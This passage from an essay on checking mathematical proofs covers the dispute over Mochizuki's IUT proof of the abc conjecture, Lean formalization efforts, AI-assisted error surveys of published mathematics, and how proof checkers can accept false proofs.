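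Mochizuki answered in October with the report that contains the example about 2 and 3. He denied that the set-up contains any contradiction, and said that Scholze and Stix had never claimed it did. He argued that using different labels for different objects is ordinary practice, as when a mathematician calls two surfaces S and T. He also said that separating the geometry from the proof of abc is meaningless, since they are the same mathematics. Joshi, who disagrees with Mochizuki on most other points, also objected to Boyd's emphasis on universes, noting that they play no part in Mochizuki's main proofs and that Scholze and Stix never mention them.

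Mochizuki appears to be right about what his critics said. Scholze and Stix wrote that, with their simplifications, Theorem 3.11 "does not become false, but trivial". They think nothing useful follows from the set-up, not that it contradicts itself. Boyd said he had nothing firmer to add about abc than they did. His report is more useful as an account of how Mochizuki thinks than as a further check of the proof.

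### What the case shows about refereeing

Mathematicians usually treat a journal's acceptance as a sign that the field will accept a result too. A journal accepted Mochizuki's IUT papers in 2020, but the field still hasn't accepted the proof. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Woit writes that mathematicians have moved on, and that belief in the proof survives among "a small circle of die-hards based in Kyoto and Nottingham". Mochizuki writes that people have verified the theory "countless times". They can't both be right about whether the published papers contain a proof, so some of the people who checked the papers have been wrong for years.

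Nobody had the authority to decide which experts were right. A journal can retract a paper, but the decision belongs to editors who have already accepted it. Critics can publish a rebuttal, and in 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered $1 million for a refereed paper that demonstrates an essential defect in inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Such a paper would be hard to write because the main complaint is that a justification is missing. Nobody can prove that no justification exists, and the author can always answer that the reader has misunderstood.

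Wiles's error could have led to a similar deadlock if he hadn't taken Katz's questions seriously, since Katz had no disproof. Mochizuki responded to persistent questions about Corollary 3.12 by concluding that the questioners were confused. He may be right, but if he isn't, referees have no way besides questions to get him to correct the proof.

Fesenko, a prominent supporter of the theory, argued that people should disregard skeptics who had not studied it continuously for two years. Woit, in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, asked why Fesenko didn't produce a clear technical refutation instead. Fesenko's condition is also biased, because someone who gets stuck after six months is likely to give up, while someone who finds the theory convincing is likely to continue. The people who complete two years will therefore mostly be believers, even if the theory is wrong.

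Supporters of expert scrutiny have a good case that human checking worked here, because the wider community refused to accept a proof that a journal had approved. Two outsiders picked out one step in a theory that runs to hundreds of pages and explained their objection to it in ten pages. Most number theorists have not built on the result, so if it is wrong, the damage is limited.

But this defends the wider community, not the referees. A reader who relied on the journal's acceptance would have counted abc as a theorem since 2021. If the critics are right, the referees spent more than seven years checking an argument and accepted it despite a gap at its most important step. If Mochizuki is right, the rest of the field has rejected a correct proof. Either way, one form of human checking failed on a problem that got far more attention than almost any other.

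The experts' refusal to accept the proof is limited evidence of how mathematicians treat doubtful proofs in general, because this one received unusual attention. Even so, six years passed between the release of the papers and a precise public objection, although the conjecture was famous and many people wanted to know whether it was still open. A doubtful paper on an obscure question would probably not attract two leading experts for a week of discussion with its author. It would remain in the literature, and other people would cite it.

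Most mathematicians who reject IUT have also not checked it themselves. They trust Scholze and Stix, much as readers of an ordinary paper trust its referees. Mochizuki describes this trust as faith, which is unfair to the extent that Scholze and Stix have published their reasons for anyone with the right training to examine. But few people have examined them in detail, so the number of mathematicians who doubt the proof is a poor measure of how many independent checks it has failed.

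A new proof of abc would not end the argument over Mochizuki's proof either. If Alpöge releases proofs for the results announced in December 2026, they could settle whether the conjecture is true, but Mochizuki could still say that he proved it first. To settle that claim, someone has to supply the missing justification for Corollary 3.12 or show that its inequality is false. Both Mochizuki's group and Project LANA have now turned to Lean for help.

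## Attempts to settle the abc conjecture with a proof assistant

When people say that a result is "in Lean", they can mean three different things. A formal statement records the claim, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A partial formalization proves some steps and assumes the others. A checked proof derives the theorem from the axioms with nothing left out, as Anthropic's files do for Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean compiles all three, though it warns about `sorry`, so the fact that code compiles doesn't show that the theorem has been proved. By December 2026, work on the abc conjecture had produced examples of each, but the only checked proof was of a weaker theorem.

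### The theorem for almost all triples

In 2025, the AI company Morph Labs used its system Trinity to formalize in Lean a weaker theorem, that the abc conjecture holds for almost all triples. Jared Duker Lichtman's *The abc conjecture is true almost always* (2025) gives a short account of the proof, which relies mainly on a 1962 estimate by de Bruijn.

The proof counts the exceptions, the triples with c at most N and rad(abc) smaller than c^(1−ε). Because a, b and c have no common factor, rad(abc) is the product of their radicals. If this product is less than N, the two smallest radicals multiply to less than N^(2/3). De Bruijn's estimate implies that few numbers share the same radical. For example, only 45 numbers up to 10,000 have radical 6. So there are not many more than N^(2/3) ways to choose the two numbers with the smallest radicals, and a + b = c determines the third. The ε lowers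 this count enough to offset the excess, so the number of exceptions is at most a constant times N^(2/3).

There are about 0.15 · N² triples. For N = 10^12, ignoring the constant, the theorem allows 100 million exceptions among about 1.5 × 10^23 triples. But N^(2/3) grows without limit, whereas the conjecture allows only finitely many exceptions, so the theorem would still be true if abc were false.

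Readers can easily miss that the "almost always" theorem is much weaker than the abc conjecture. Lenz's *The abc conjecture in number theory is true* comes from a fact-checking service that has AI models debate a claim. The model arguing that abc is true cited the theorem in support, and a reviewing model had to point out the difference.

### Mochizuki's skeleton code

Mochizuki's own group in Kyoto has started formalizing IUT in Lean. In an April progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) welcomes the prospect of verification but says it matters less to him than using Lean as a means of communication, because he considers the logic of the theory "rather simple".

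He describes a vicious cycle in which mathematicians won't study the theory seriously without some confidence that it is correct, but can't get that confidence without studying it. When he tells them that the disputed part is elementary, they feel insulted or refuse to believe that abc could follow from anything so simple. He hopes that a Lean file could break the cycle by giving them a precise record of the logic, which a machine can process in a fraction of a second.

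The plan has five stages, and it starts near the end of the argument:

1. The disputed step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12.
2. The proof of Theorem 3.11, assuming the first two IUT papers.
3. Those two papers, assuming earlier work.
4. The earlier work, which Mochizuki and others published between 1995 and 2015.
5. The numerical estimates that lead from the corollary to abc.

Mochizuki expects that his group will have to write the first two stages itself. He thinks other people could do most of the rest, perhaps with AI, because many more mathematicians understand that material and nobody disputes it. The Fermat run suggests that he is right about using AI for background theory. But in April his group was still early in Stage 1.

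The code so far covers only part of that stage. Mochizuki splits the disputed step in two by adding an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which is not in the published papers. The existing code covers the second part, from this result to Corollary 3.12. His group was still working on code for the first part, from Theorem 3.11 to Theorem 3.11.5.

A toy example shows how little such code can prove without the rest. Mochizuki's strategy ends by bounding the total size D, and with small numbers that step could look like this in Lean:

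```lean
theorem bounded (D : ℝ) (h : 4 * D ≤ D + 30) : D ≤ 10 := by linarith
```

`h` is an assumption, and `linarith` is a tactic that does routine algebra with inequalities. Lean accepts the proof. The file contains no `sorry`, and a list of its axioms shows nothing unusual, because the assumption is part of the theorem's statement. But the hard part is proving `h` for the D that matters, which the file doesn't attempt.

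Mochizuki's code may do far more than this. But in April he said it needed more detail before he could release it publicly, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it proves or assumes the compatibility that his critics question. Even a finished Stage 1 would show only that the corollary follows from Theorem 3.11 as the group has written it in Lean.

He does report one success, in explaining IUT to some arithmetic geometers who knew Lean thoroughly but the theory only superficially. He says the discussions went through the usual cycle of hopelessness and frustration until the code got them out of it. He doesn't name these people or say whether they now accept the proof of abc. If he meant the members of Project LANA, their own report three months later was less positive.

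### Project LANA

The second project, LANA, began in secret under Fumiharu Kato, who started preparing in autumn 2023. The team began working in earnest in September 2024 and announced the project on 31 March 2026. New Scientist covered the "secret project" the following month. LANA stands for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry", the field that studies how much of a curve one can recover from its fundamental group. Besides checking IUT, the team wants to build a Lean library of the field's main theorems, which would be useful whether or not Mochizuki's proof is verified.

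Kato got the idea from an earlier success. In December 2020, Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize one of his own difficult theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz completed the formalization in July 2022. Commelin and Topaz are now core members of LANA. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), a collection of statements from the project's Japanese host, Commelin recalls that people then asked him whether Lean should be used on IUT. He answered that it would make sense only if IUT experts from Japan took part.

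LANA has such an expert in Yuichiro Hoshi, Mochizuki's colleague, who is also working on the Kyoto code. His job was to explain the theory to the others, especially how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. The team met for intensive sessions in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. They spent more than a year on discussion because, as Kato explained, nobody can translate such an argument into Lean without understanding it.

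After 18 months, about as long as Scholze's theorem had taken from challenge to finished proof, they were stuck. Topaz said that they had repeatedly reached the same point from different directions. They could now state that point precisely enough to write it in Lean. Hoshi said with regret that many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall there", and he blamed his own shortcomings.

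Hoshi's statement seems to me the most telling of these.

He knows the theory about as well as anyone except Mochizuki and wanted to convince his colleagues, who had good reason to listen. Kiran Kedlaya, another core member, had already concluded that the inconsistency people saw in the report by Scholze and Stix came from a miscommunication, and he promised to "expend social capital" on bringing a positive verdict to other arithmetic geometers. It would have been hard to find outside experts much more sympathetic to IUT.

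The team published an interim report on 17 July. ZEN University announced that LANA had "not been able to conclude" whether IUT proves abc. Four days later, New Scientist ran a headline that the effort "has made no progress", according to the coverage that Lenz collects. That describes the proof's status fairly but is a little harsh on the team, which had reduced a dispute about hundreds of pages to one compatibility condition. The report calls this unproved condition "not manifestly false", in a passage that a commenter quotes under a post by Peter Woit.

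In *Various and Sundry*, Woit (2026) writes that LANA found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix said there was one in 2018, and that the team for some reason calls it a "wall". He concludes that the journal published a proof with a gap and that its refereeing failed. He calls this a non-expert opinion and says he no longer consults experts on the matter, largely because they told him it was a waste of time. But "gap" seems the right word for a step that the team couldn't justify even with Hoshi's help.

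### Why the test can succeed but not fail

A complete formal proof of abc would settle the conjecture, whatever method it used. Its final statement would mention only whole numbers, their radicals and powers, so a reader could check what it means without knowing what a Hodge theater is. If the proof used IUT and passed the usual checks, the skeptics would have to accept that abc is true, and Kedlaya wouldn't need to rely much on his standing among mathematicians.

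The skeptics have no equivalent way to win. A proof assistant can reject a particular argument, but it can't show that nobody will find a better one. For example, Roby's argument about divided powers failed in Lean, but his result still held. Someone who gets stuck formalizing IUT may have found a real hole or may not have understood the author, and the proof assistant's output looks the same in both cases.

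New Scientist quotes a mathematician named Saha as saying that the July report is "fully consistent" with the view that the theory has serious gaps. That is true, but a stall is also consistent with a correct theory that is very hard to explain. The stall is therefore some evidence against the proof, but far from a refutation. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound proof had an even chance of stalling by July 2026 and a faulty one was certain to stall. Someone who had thought the proof 10 percent likely to be sound should then lower that estimate to about 5 percent.

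A more limited formal refutation is possible. If LANA writes its compatibility condition in Lean, somebody could in principle prove the condition false, and a kernel could check that proof. Mochizuki could still answer that LANA had formalized the wrong condition. He has said much the same about Scholze and Stix. The test would be fairer if he agreed in advance that LANA's formal version expresses what his proof needs. Either a proof or a disproof would then count. Kato has said that the team will continue its dialogue with Mochizuki.

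For now, neither project has produced a checked proof of abc or of Corollary 3.12.

### The announcement of December 2026

In early December, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and an unnamed colleague had obtained a proof of abc by another route. He wrote that they had done this "heavily heavily using Claude", a couple of days after the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Hunt's list of their other announcements includes abc over number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials, such as √2, to the rationals. The ordinary conjecture covers only the rationals.

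The list also includes an effective version of Mordell's conjecture. Gerd Faltings proved in 1983 that certain equations have only finitely many rational solutions, but his theorem gives no general way to tell when one has found them all. An effective version would limit how far one has to search. Number theorists have wanted some of the results on this list for decades.

The 41 Lean files he released contain no proofs, and anyone can write a file like that. For the ordinary abc conjecture, using Mathlib's definition of the radical, it might look like this:

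```lean
import Mathlib
open UniqueFactorizationMonoid

theorem abc (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) :
    ∃ K : ℝ, ∀ a b c : ℕ,
      0 < a → 0 < b → Nat.Coprime a b → a + b = c →
      (c : ℝ) < K * ((radical (a * b * c) : ℕ) : ℝ) ^ (1 + ε) := by
  sorry
```

This version of the conjecture leaves the constant K unspecified. Everything before the last line is a formal statement of the conjecture, which someone could have written years ago without knowing how to prove it.

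Statement files are still useful. They commit an author to an exact claim, which others can compare with known examples before seeing any proof, as Dimitrov and Venkatesh did with Mochizuki's inequality. They can also serve as the trusted statements for comparator once somebody has read them carefully, which will be easy for ordinary abc but harder for some of the other results. According to Hunt, Alpöge wrote that the key to the work was finding "the right definition", and readers will have to judge that definition for themselves.

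Alpöge's record is a good reason to take the announcement seriously. His November proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with complete Lean code, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community as having "full confidence" in it. But that confidence came from checking the code, and there is no abc proof to check. Spider's Web's *Matematyk z Anthropic ogłosił, że rozwiązał kilka największych zagadek. Z pomocą Claude'a* (2026) ("Anthropic mathematician announces he has solved several of the greatest puzzles, with Claude's help") makes the same point about abc.

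As of 8 December 2026, abc therefore remained unproved. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic araştırmacısı, yapay zekayla matematiğin önemli problemlerini çözdüğünü öne sürdü* (2026) ("Anthropic researcher says he has solved important problems in mathematics with AI") reported that day that Alpöge planned to publish the proofs soon. If they are published as complete Lean code, others could check the proof of ordinary abc within days, even if understanding it takes much longer.

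## How often refereed mathematics turns out to be wrong

Mochizuki's papers are so famous that any reader can find out they are disputed. For an ordinary paper, the journal's acceptance is often the reader's main evidence that the mathematics is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on how often accepted mathematics turns out to be wrong. Mathematicians disagree widely about how often this happens, partly because "wrong" can mean anything from a misprint to a theorem with a counterexample.

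### Four kinds of error

The mildest errors are slips, which an informed reader can correct on sight. For example, the paper on regular primes has "denominators" where it should have "numerators".

A local gap is an unjustified step that an expert can justify without changing the plan of the proof. The proof of a famous theorem in economics seems to have one. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot agree to disagree once their opinions are common knowledge. In 2026, software from the company Axiom Math flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Scott Kominers, who teaches the theorem at Harvard, asked his colleagues about the assumption, and they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew this. The title calls the proof broken, which is a strong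 word for a proof with a local gap.

When a proof of a true theorem is wrong, a step it depends on fails, and repairing it takes a different argument. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map. Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later, and nobody had a correct proof until 1976.

A false theorem has a counterexample. Some false theorems can be corrected with a small change, such as requiring n to be at least 3, but others, like Waraszkiewicz's theorem about curves in the plane, can't be.

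A single refereed paper can contain several errors. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a counterexample to a lemma in a published paper and found that the main theorem didn't need the lemma. But the paper also misdescribed a definition on which all its later results relied. The referee and the person who sent the counterexample had apparently both missed this. The author thinks the second error is fixable but "highly fiddly".

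A reader who only cites a theorem needs it to be true, but one who wants to reuse the method also needs the proof to work. A proof assistant would reject a proof with any of the four kinds of error, even a misprint in a formula. An error rate that counts all four together will therefore look alarming but be of little use to either reader.

### Counts of published corrections

The oldest way to estimate the error rate is to count the corrections and retractions that journals publish. Joseph Grcar surveyed corrections in mathematics for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2013. These counts mix all four kinds of error, because a journal may print a correction for a wrong sign or for a false theorem. They can also include papers retracted for plagiarism, whose proofs may be correct. Their main weakness is that they include only errors that somebody noticed and a journal acknowledged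 in print.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that journals rarely publish corrections. A flawed paper usually stays as it is, he says, while the correction "lives in the folklore of the community". In an example from his own work, a proof in a paper he co-wrote in 2023 misdescribes some of the maps it uses. His co-author told him about the mistake months before an AI model found it. The theorem still seems to hold, but until he wrote about the error, readers of the journal had no way to know that the proof was wrong.

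Nobody knows what fraction of serious errors lead to a printed correction. If, for example, mathematicians notice half of them, authors hear about half of those, and half of those are corrected in print, then a correction rate of 1 percent would mean that 8 percent of papers had serious errors. A count of retractions would also class Mochizuki's papers as sound, because they have not been retracted.

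Collections of famous mistakes are an even worse guide to how common errors are. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) discusses errors by highly regarded mathematicians, some of which went undetected for many years after publication, along with Brent's own. These show that a mathematician's reputation doesn't guarantee a correct proof, but Brent chose them because they are instructive, so they aren't a representative sample.

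### Rivin's machine review

AI has made it possible to check papers that nobody had complained about. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, November 2025) reported a review of tens of thousands of papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post their work. Rivin's system had an AI model produce its own proof of a paper's results, then compared the two. It flagged errors in 11.4 percent of papers on dynamical systems (2,347 of 20,666), 9.6 percent of those on numerical analysis, and 6.1 percent of those on category theory (228 of 3,720).

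Rivin doesn't separate the papers that passed refereeing from the rest, so these are not error rates for refereed mathematics. Authors usually post a paper before a journal accepts it, and some never submit it to one.

The figures are also inconsistent in ways that a careful referee would have questioned. The abstract gives a total of over 37,000 papers, the conclusion gives over 65,000, and the papers in the table of error rates add up to 48,996. Rivin gives the rate for category theory as 6.1 percent in some places and 0 percent in others, and he discusses possible reasons for the zero. He calls 6.1 percent the lowest rate, although the same sentence gives 3.6 percent for geometric topology. The 3.6 percent figure comes from 446 papers, but his table of recommended journals for geometric topology covers 13,198.

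More importantly, some of the flagged errors may not be real. Rivin reports errors in seven papers by Leonhard Euler. The system's verdict on four of them was "both wrong", meaning that the model's own attempt also failed, and its verdict on another was only that the paper was incomplete. The system also faulted a paper by Dirichlet on prime numbers, partly for stating some standard relations without proof, although Rivin agrees that the main theorem is valid. Rivin says being a mathematician helped him validate the output, but he does not describe any systematic check of the flagged errors by people.

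Without such a check, we can't infer how many papers are faulty from the 11.4 percent that the system flagged. Suppose the system catches 60 percent of faulty papers. If it never flags a sound one, about 19 percent of the dynamical systems papers are faulty. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound papers, about 12 percent are faulty, and if it wrongly flags 10 percent, under 3 percent are faulty.

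### Searches for counterexamples

An explicit counterexample is much easier to confirm than a general complaint about a proof. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a study based on this idea in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and four colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, had the model GPT-6.1 Sol pick out the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for counterexamples to them. Each counterexample then went through verification, though Gehrunger's post doesn't specify whether people or the model did this. The study classified the results by severity:

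| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| False as written, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Nearly two-thirds of the earlier papers had a main theorem that was false as written. In about nine out of ten of these, the authors had either worded a clear idea badly or made a mistake that was easy to fix.

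This method can find slips and false theorems but not wrong proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample. It would have missed the gap in Wiles's 1993 manuscript, for example. The total number of faulty papers could therefore be much higher than the table shows.

The last row covers 39 of the earlier papers but only two of the later ones. At the earlier rate, it would cover about eight of the 137 later papers. The chance of getting two or fewer is about 1 percent, so the drop is probably not luck. Gehrunger's main explanation is that authors have begun to run their own AI checks before posting. He adds that some of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that errors in such papers may be harder for a model to spot. In that case, the number of errors found would fall even if the papers were no better.

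Castillo-Ramirez tried something similar on published journal papers, using AI to check a few dozen in his own research areas. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. Some of these papers stated theorems that have counterexamples. If "a few dozen" means about 40, then at least one paper in eight had a real mistake. His result is more relevant to refereed mathematics than those of the larger studies, because he used published papers and confirmed every flag. But the sample is tiny, he chose it by interest, and, as he notes, he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

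### What AI reviewers miss

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) measured how much such checks miss by testing two AI methods on 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later corrected a specific mistake. Even with eight attempts at each paper, both methods missed roughly 40 percent of the known mistakes. They also reported several problems per paper that matched none of the known mistakes.

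A larger test is MathErrataBench, which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It contains 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues, most of which the team found through the authors' own later corrections. The count excludes typos and routine omitted algebra. The issues include 210 broken proof steps, 173 missing or violated assumptions, and 224 overclaims, where a theorem or the surrounding text claims more than the mathematics supports. In one overclaim, a theorem states that the error shrinks like h⁴ as the step size h gets smaller, but expanding the formula gives only h³.

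The team rated each issue by how much work it would take to repair. A minor issue needs only a short, routine fix that doesn't weaken any substantive claim. A moderate one needs a real argument or a limited weakening of a claim. A serious one needs an essentially new proof or a major weakening of a claim, or has no known repair. The team rated only 47 of the 717 issues serious.

None of this, including the average of 3.6 issues per paper, gives the rate of errors in mathematics as a whole, because the team chose papers whose authors had posted corrections. The sample may also leave out the worst errors, since authors who find a fatal flaw may withdraw a paper instead of correcting it.

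The test is more useful for judging AI reviewers. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 11 models, found 77 percent of the known issues and 45 of the 47 serious ones, so the newest models are much better at this than one would expect from Rivin's figures. But it found every known issue in only 92 of the 200 papers. It also reported about 15 problems per paper, or about 3,000 in all, of which only about 555 matched a known issue. The rest could be false alarms or real errors that the authors never corrected, and the scoring doesn't distinguish them. Getting an error rate from these models would still require checking the unmatched reports by hand.

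### Formal proofs as audits

Formalizing a published proof is a more thorough way to examine it, but it takes much more work, so until recently people did this for only a few theorems.

The best-known case is the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74 percent of space, the share filled by oranges stacked in the usual pyramid. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and several gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After four years, the panel reported that it was "99% certain" of the proof but couldn't certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005.

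Hales responded to the missing 1 percent with a project called Flyspeck. In 2010, he and his colleagues published a revision of the argument with a list of errata in the original, none of which overturned the theorem. The team completed a formal proof in 2014, after about 20 work-years. They formalized a reorganized version of the proof, so, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer did not check exactly the text that the referees had read.

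The referees were right about the theorem, but one success can't show that 99 percent was the right level of confidence. A panel that was right only 70 percent of the time would probably have been right about this theorem too.

A more ordinary example is the gap that Gouëzel and Shchur repaired with Isabelle in a proof about the Morse lemma. The lemma concerns paths in hyperbolic spaces, where lines spread apart much faster than on a flat surface. It guarantees that a whole path stays close to the direct route if no part of it is too roundabout. Shchur published a sharp bound on how close in 2013, and Gouëzel found the gap when he tried to formalize the argument. The theorem was still true, but the faulty proof stood for six years, and the repair needed a separate paper.

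Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize the proof of a theorem that no one had refereed yet. The theorem came from his work with Dustin Clausen on new foundations for a large part of analysis, and he wasn't sure that anyone else had gone through the details of the proof. The project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. After half a year, the team had checked the part that worried him most and found only small inaccuracies, though Scholze recalled that one had made him a little nervous.

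The proof used a kind of size defined as the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers, and it wrongly assumed that some member of the set always attains this bound. For example, the greatest lower bound of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is 0, but none of them is 0. The repair needed only minor changes, but Scholze thought an informal check would probably have missed the problem. No journal had accepted the theorem yet, so this wasn't a failure of refereeing. It shows how small an oversight can be in the work of someone who has thought hard about every step and is actively worried about mistakes.

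### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

The largest audit so far covers the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of every finite group. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

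The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was incomplete when Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that it was finished. One large case relied on an unfinished manuscript. Specialists knew about this gap, the largest in the proof, but it took about 20 years to fill. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did so in 2004, in two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages.

In October 2026, Axiom announced a formal proof that its AI agents had written in 24 days. Leaving aside the definitions behind the final statement, the project is valuable as an audit because the agents had to deal with hundreds of specialized articles, many of which few people have read closely. They found many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but the company counts 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that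 it had to resolve.

That is about one for every 440 pages. They affect at most about 7 percent of the articles, if each is in a different one. But 7 percent isn't an error rate, because a deviation isn't necessarily an error and the agents may have avoided other errors without noticing them. Axiom said it would publish the full list of errata in consultation with group theorists, who can judge how serious each problem is.

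The most substantial problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main components of the proof. The theorem concerns involutions, which are symmetries that cancel out when done twice. For any group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, where "normal" means that the subgroup can be factored out of G. The elements of G that commute with an involution t form a subgroup C, called the centralizer of t. G is unbalanced if, for some t, O(C) is not contained in O(G).

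The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form an unbalanced group. Let t swap the first two cards. Any rearrangement of the other three commutes with t, and the odd part of t's centralizer consists of the three ways to rotate those cards. The whole group's only normal subgroup of odd order contains just the rearrangement that leaves every card in place, so it doesn't contain the odd part of the centralizer. The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups in which this happens.

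*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. The theorem is still true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by another route. For 40 years, the incorrect proof was part of the classification, one of the best-known results in mathematics.

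The classification and everything mathematicians had built on it survived, as supporters of expert scrutiny can point out. But the flaw was in a published proof by specialists, and the assertion was false, not just unproved. Anyone who cited it for another purpose could have reached a false conclusion.

### Two errors by Voevodsky

All these audits left the main theorem intact, but one of Vladimir Voevodsky's published theorems turned out to be false. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov announced that a certain kind of algebraic structure can encode every shape, if one ignores stretching and bending. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that such structures can't encode even an ordinary sphere.

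Simpson had not found the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof, so it wasn't clear to everyone which of the two papers was wrong. Voevodsky later recalled that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's paper and more than 20 after their own. For those 15 years, the literature contained two incompatible results. A consistent proof assistant could not have accepted both if they were stated with the same definitions.

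Voevodsky made another mistake in a paper from the early 1990s that was important for the work that later won him a Fields Medal. He found it himself in 1999 or 2000, when he was lecturing on the subject and Pierre Deligne was checking his notes step by step. A key lemma was false as stated, but he was able to replace it with a weaker and more complicated one. By then, several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the mistake.

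These cases show that false results can pass refereeing and go undetected through years of use. But they concern one mathematician working in an area where arguments are unusually hard to check, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Why nobody has a trustworthy rate

Completed formal proofs can't be used to estimate how many published theorems are false, because nobody can complete a formal proof of a false theorem in a sound system. Every theorem on a list of successful formalizations would be true even if a third of all published theorems were false. People who get stuck formalizing a false theorem tend to contact the author or give up, and neither outcome gets publicity. The intermediate results in a project such as Axiom's are a better sample, since nobody chose them for being formalizable. But they all belong to one field, and specialists had already spent decades revising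 the proof they come from.

The evidence is stronger on how serious the known errors are. In the MathArena study, about 91 percent of the papers with a counterexample needed at most a simple repair. In MathErrataBench, 93 percent of the issues were minor or moderate. The figures are not really comparable, because the studies define severity differently and neither covers only refereed papers. Still, they agree with the audits, where people nearly always saved the theorem. Some of this agreement is due to selection, since authors are more likely to correct an error they can fix, and people mostly choose to formalize theorems they already believe.

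A search of almost any large body of mathematics turns up errors. False theorems that nobody can rescue seem to be much rarer, though no one can reliably estimate how many there are. A reader therefore has much better grounds for believing a typical refereed theorem than for believing that every step of its published proof is right.

To estimate how often refereed theorems are false, researchers would have to choose theorems at random, write each statement formally, and try to both prove and disprove it. They would also have to report every theorem they could neither prove nor disprove. This would have been hopeless when the Flyspeck project took 20 work-years. AI can now formalize hundreds of articles in a few weeks, so a sample of a few hundred theorems looks feasible. If none of 300 were false, the rate of false theorems would very likely be below 1 percent.

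## How proof checkers come to accept false proofs

In 2026 Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture and two invalid proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, each no longer than a page. A survey that treated the proof assistant's verdict as final would count all three as correct.

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Even one is serious, because a single contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose a checker accepts both a statement P and its opposite. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q, and since P is also false, Q must be true. People therefore demonstrate a soundness bug by getting the checker to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), about a large collaboration that used Lean, calls such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". They seemed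 less rare the following summer, when people began using AI to search for them.

### Where a checker can go wrong

The logic could be contradictory, in which case even a perfectly written program would accept false theorems. This is the least likely failure. Translations between Lean's kind of logic and set theory with some very large infinite sets already tie the consistency of one to that of the other. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer match. If a statement concerns only whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, as Fermat's Last Theorem, abc and the Collatz conjecture do, Lean's logic can prove it exactly when that version of set theory can. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean a contradiction in a theory that set theorists have studied for decades.

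Programmers then have to turn the logic into a working kernel, and they can forget a check. Most of the bugs found in 2026 were of this kind.

The kernel also depends on other software. A compiler translates it into machine code, a runtime system manages its memory, and a library called GMP does its arithmetic on large numbers, because unfolding the definition of addition would take far too long for numbers with a hundred digits. If GMP gives a wrong product, the kernel can accept a false equation.

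Finally, some features of Lean bypass the kernel. One debugging option turns off the kernel's checks. Another feature, `native_decide`, runs a compiled program and adds its answer to the proof as an axiom. This is much faster than having the kernel work the answer out from the definitions, but it means trusting the whole compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which examines tests of AI provers, describes a bug in `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a useful theorem. In versions before 4.20.0, `apply?` could report success without the kernel having checked the theorem and without the usual warning about `sorry`.

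### The bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

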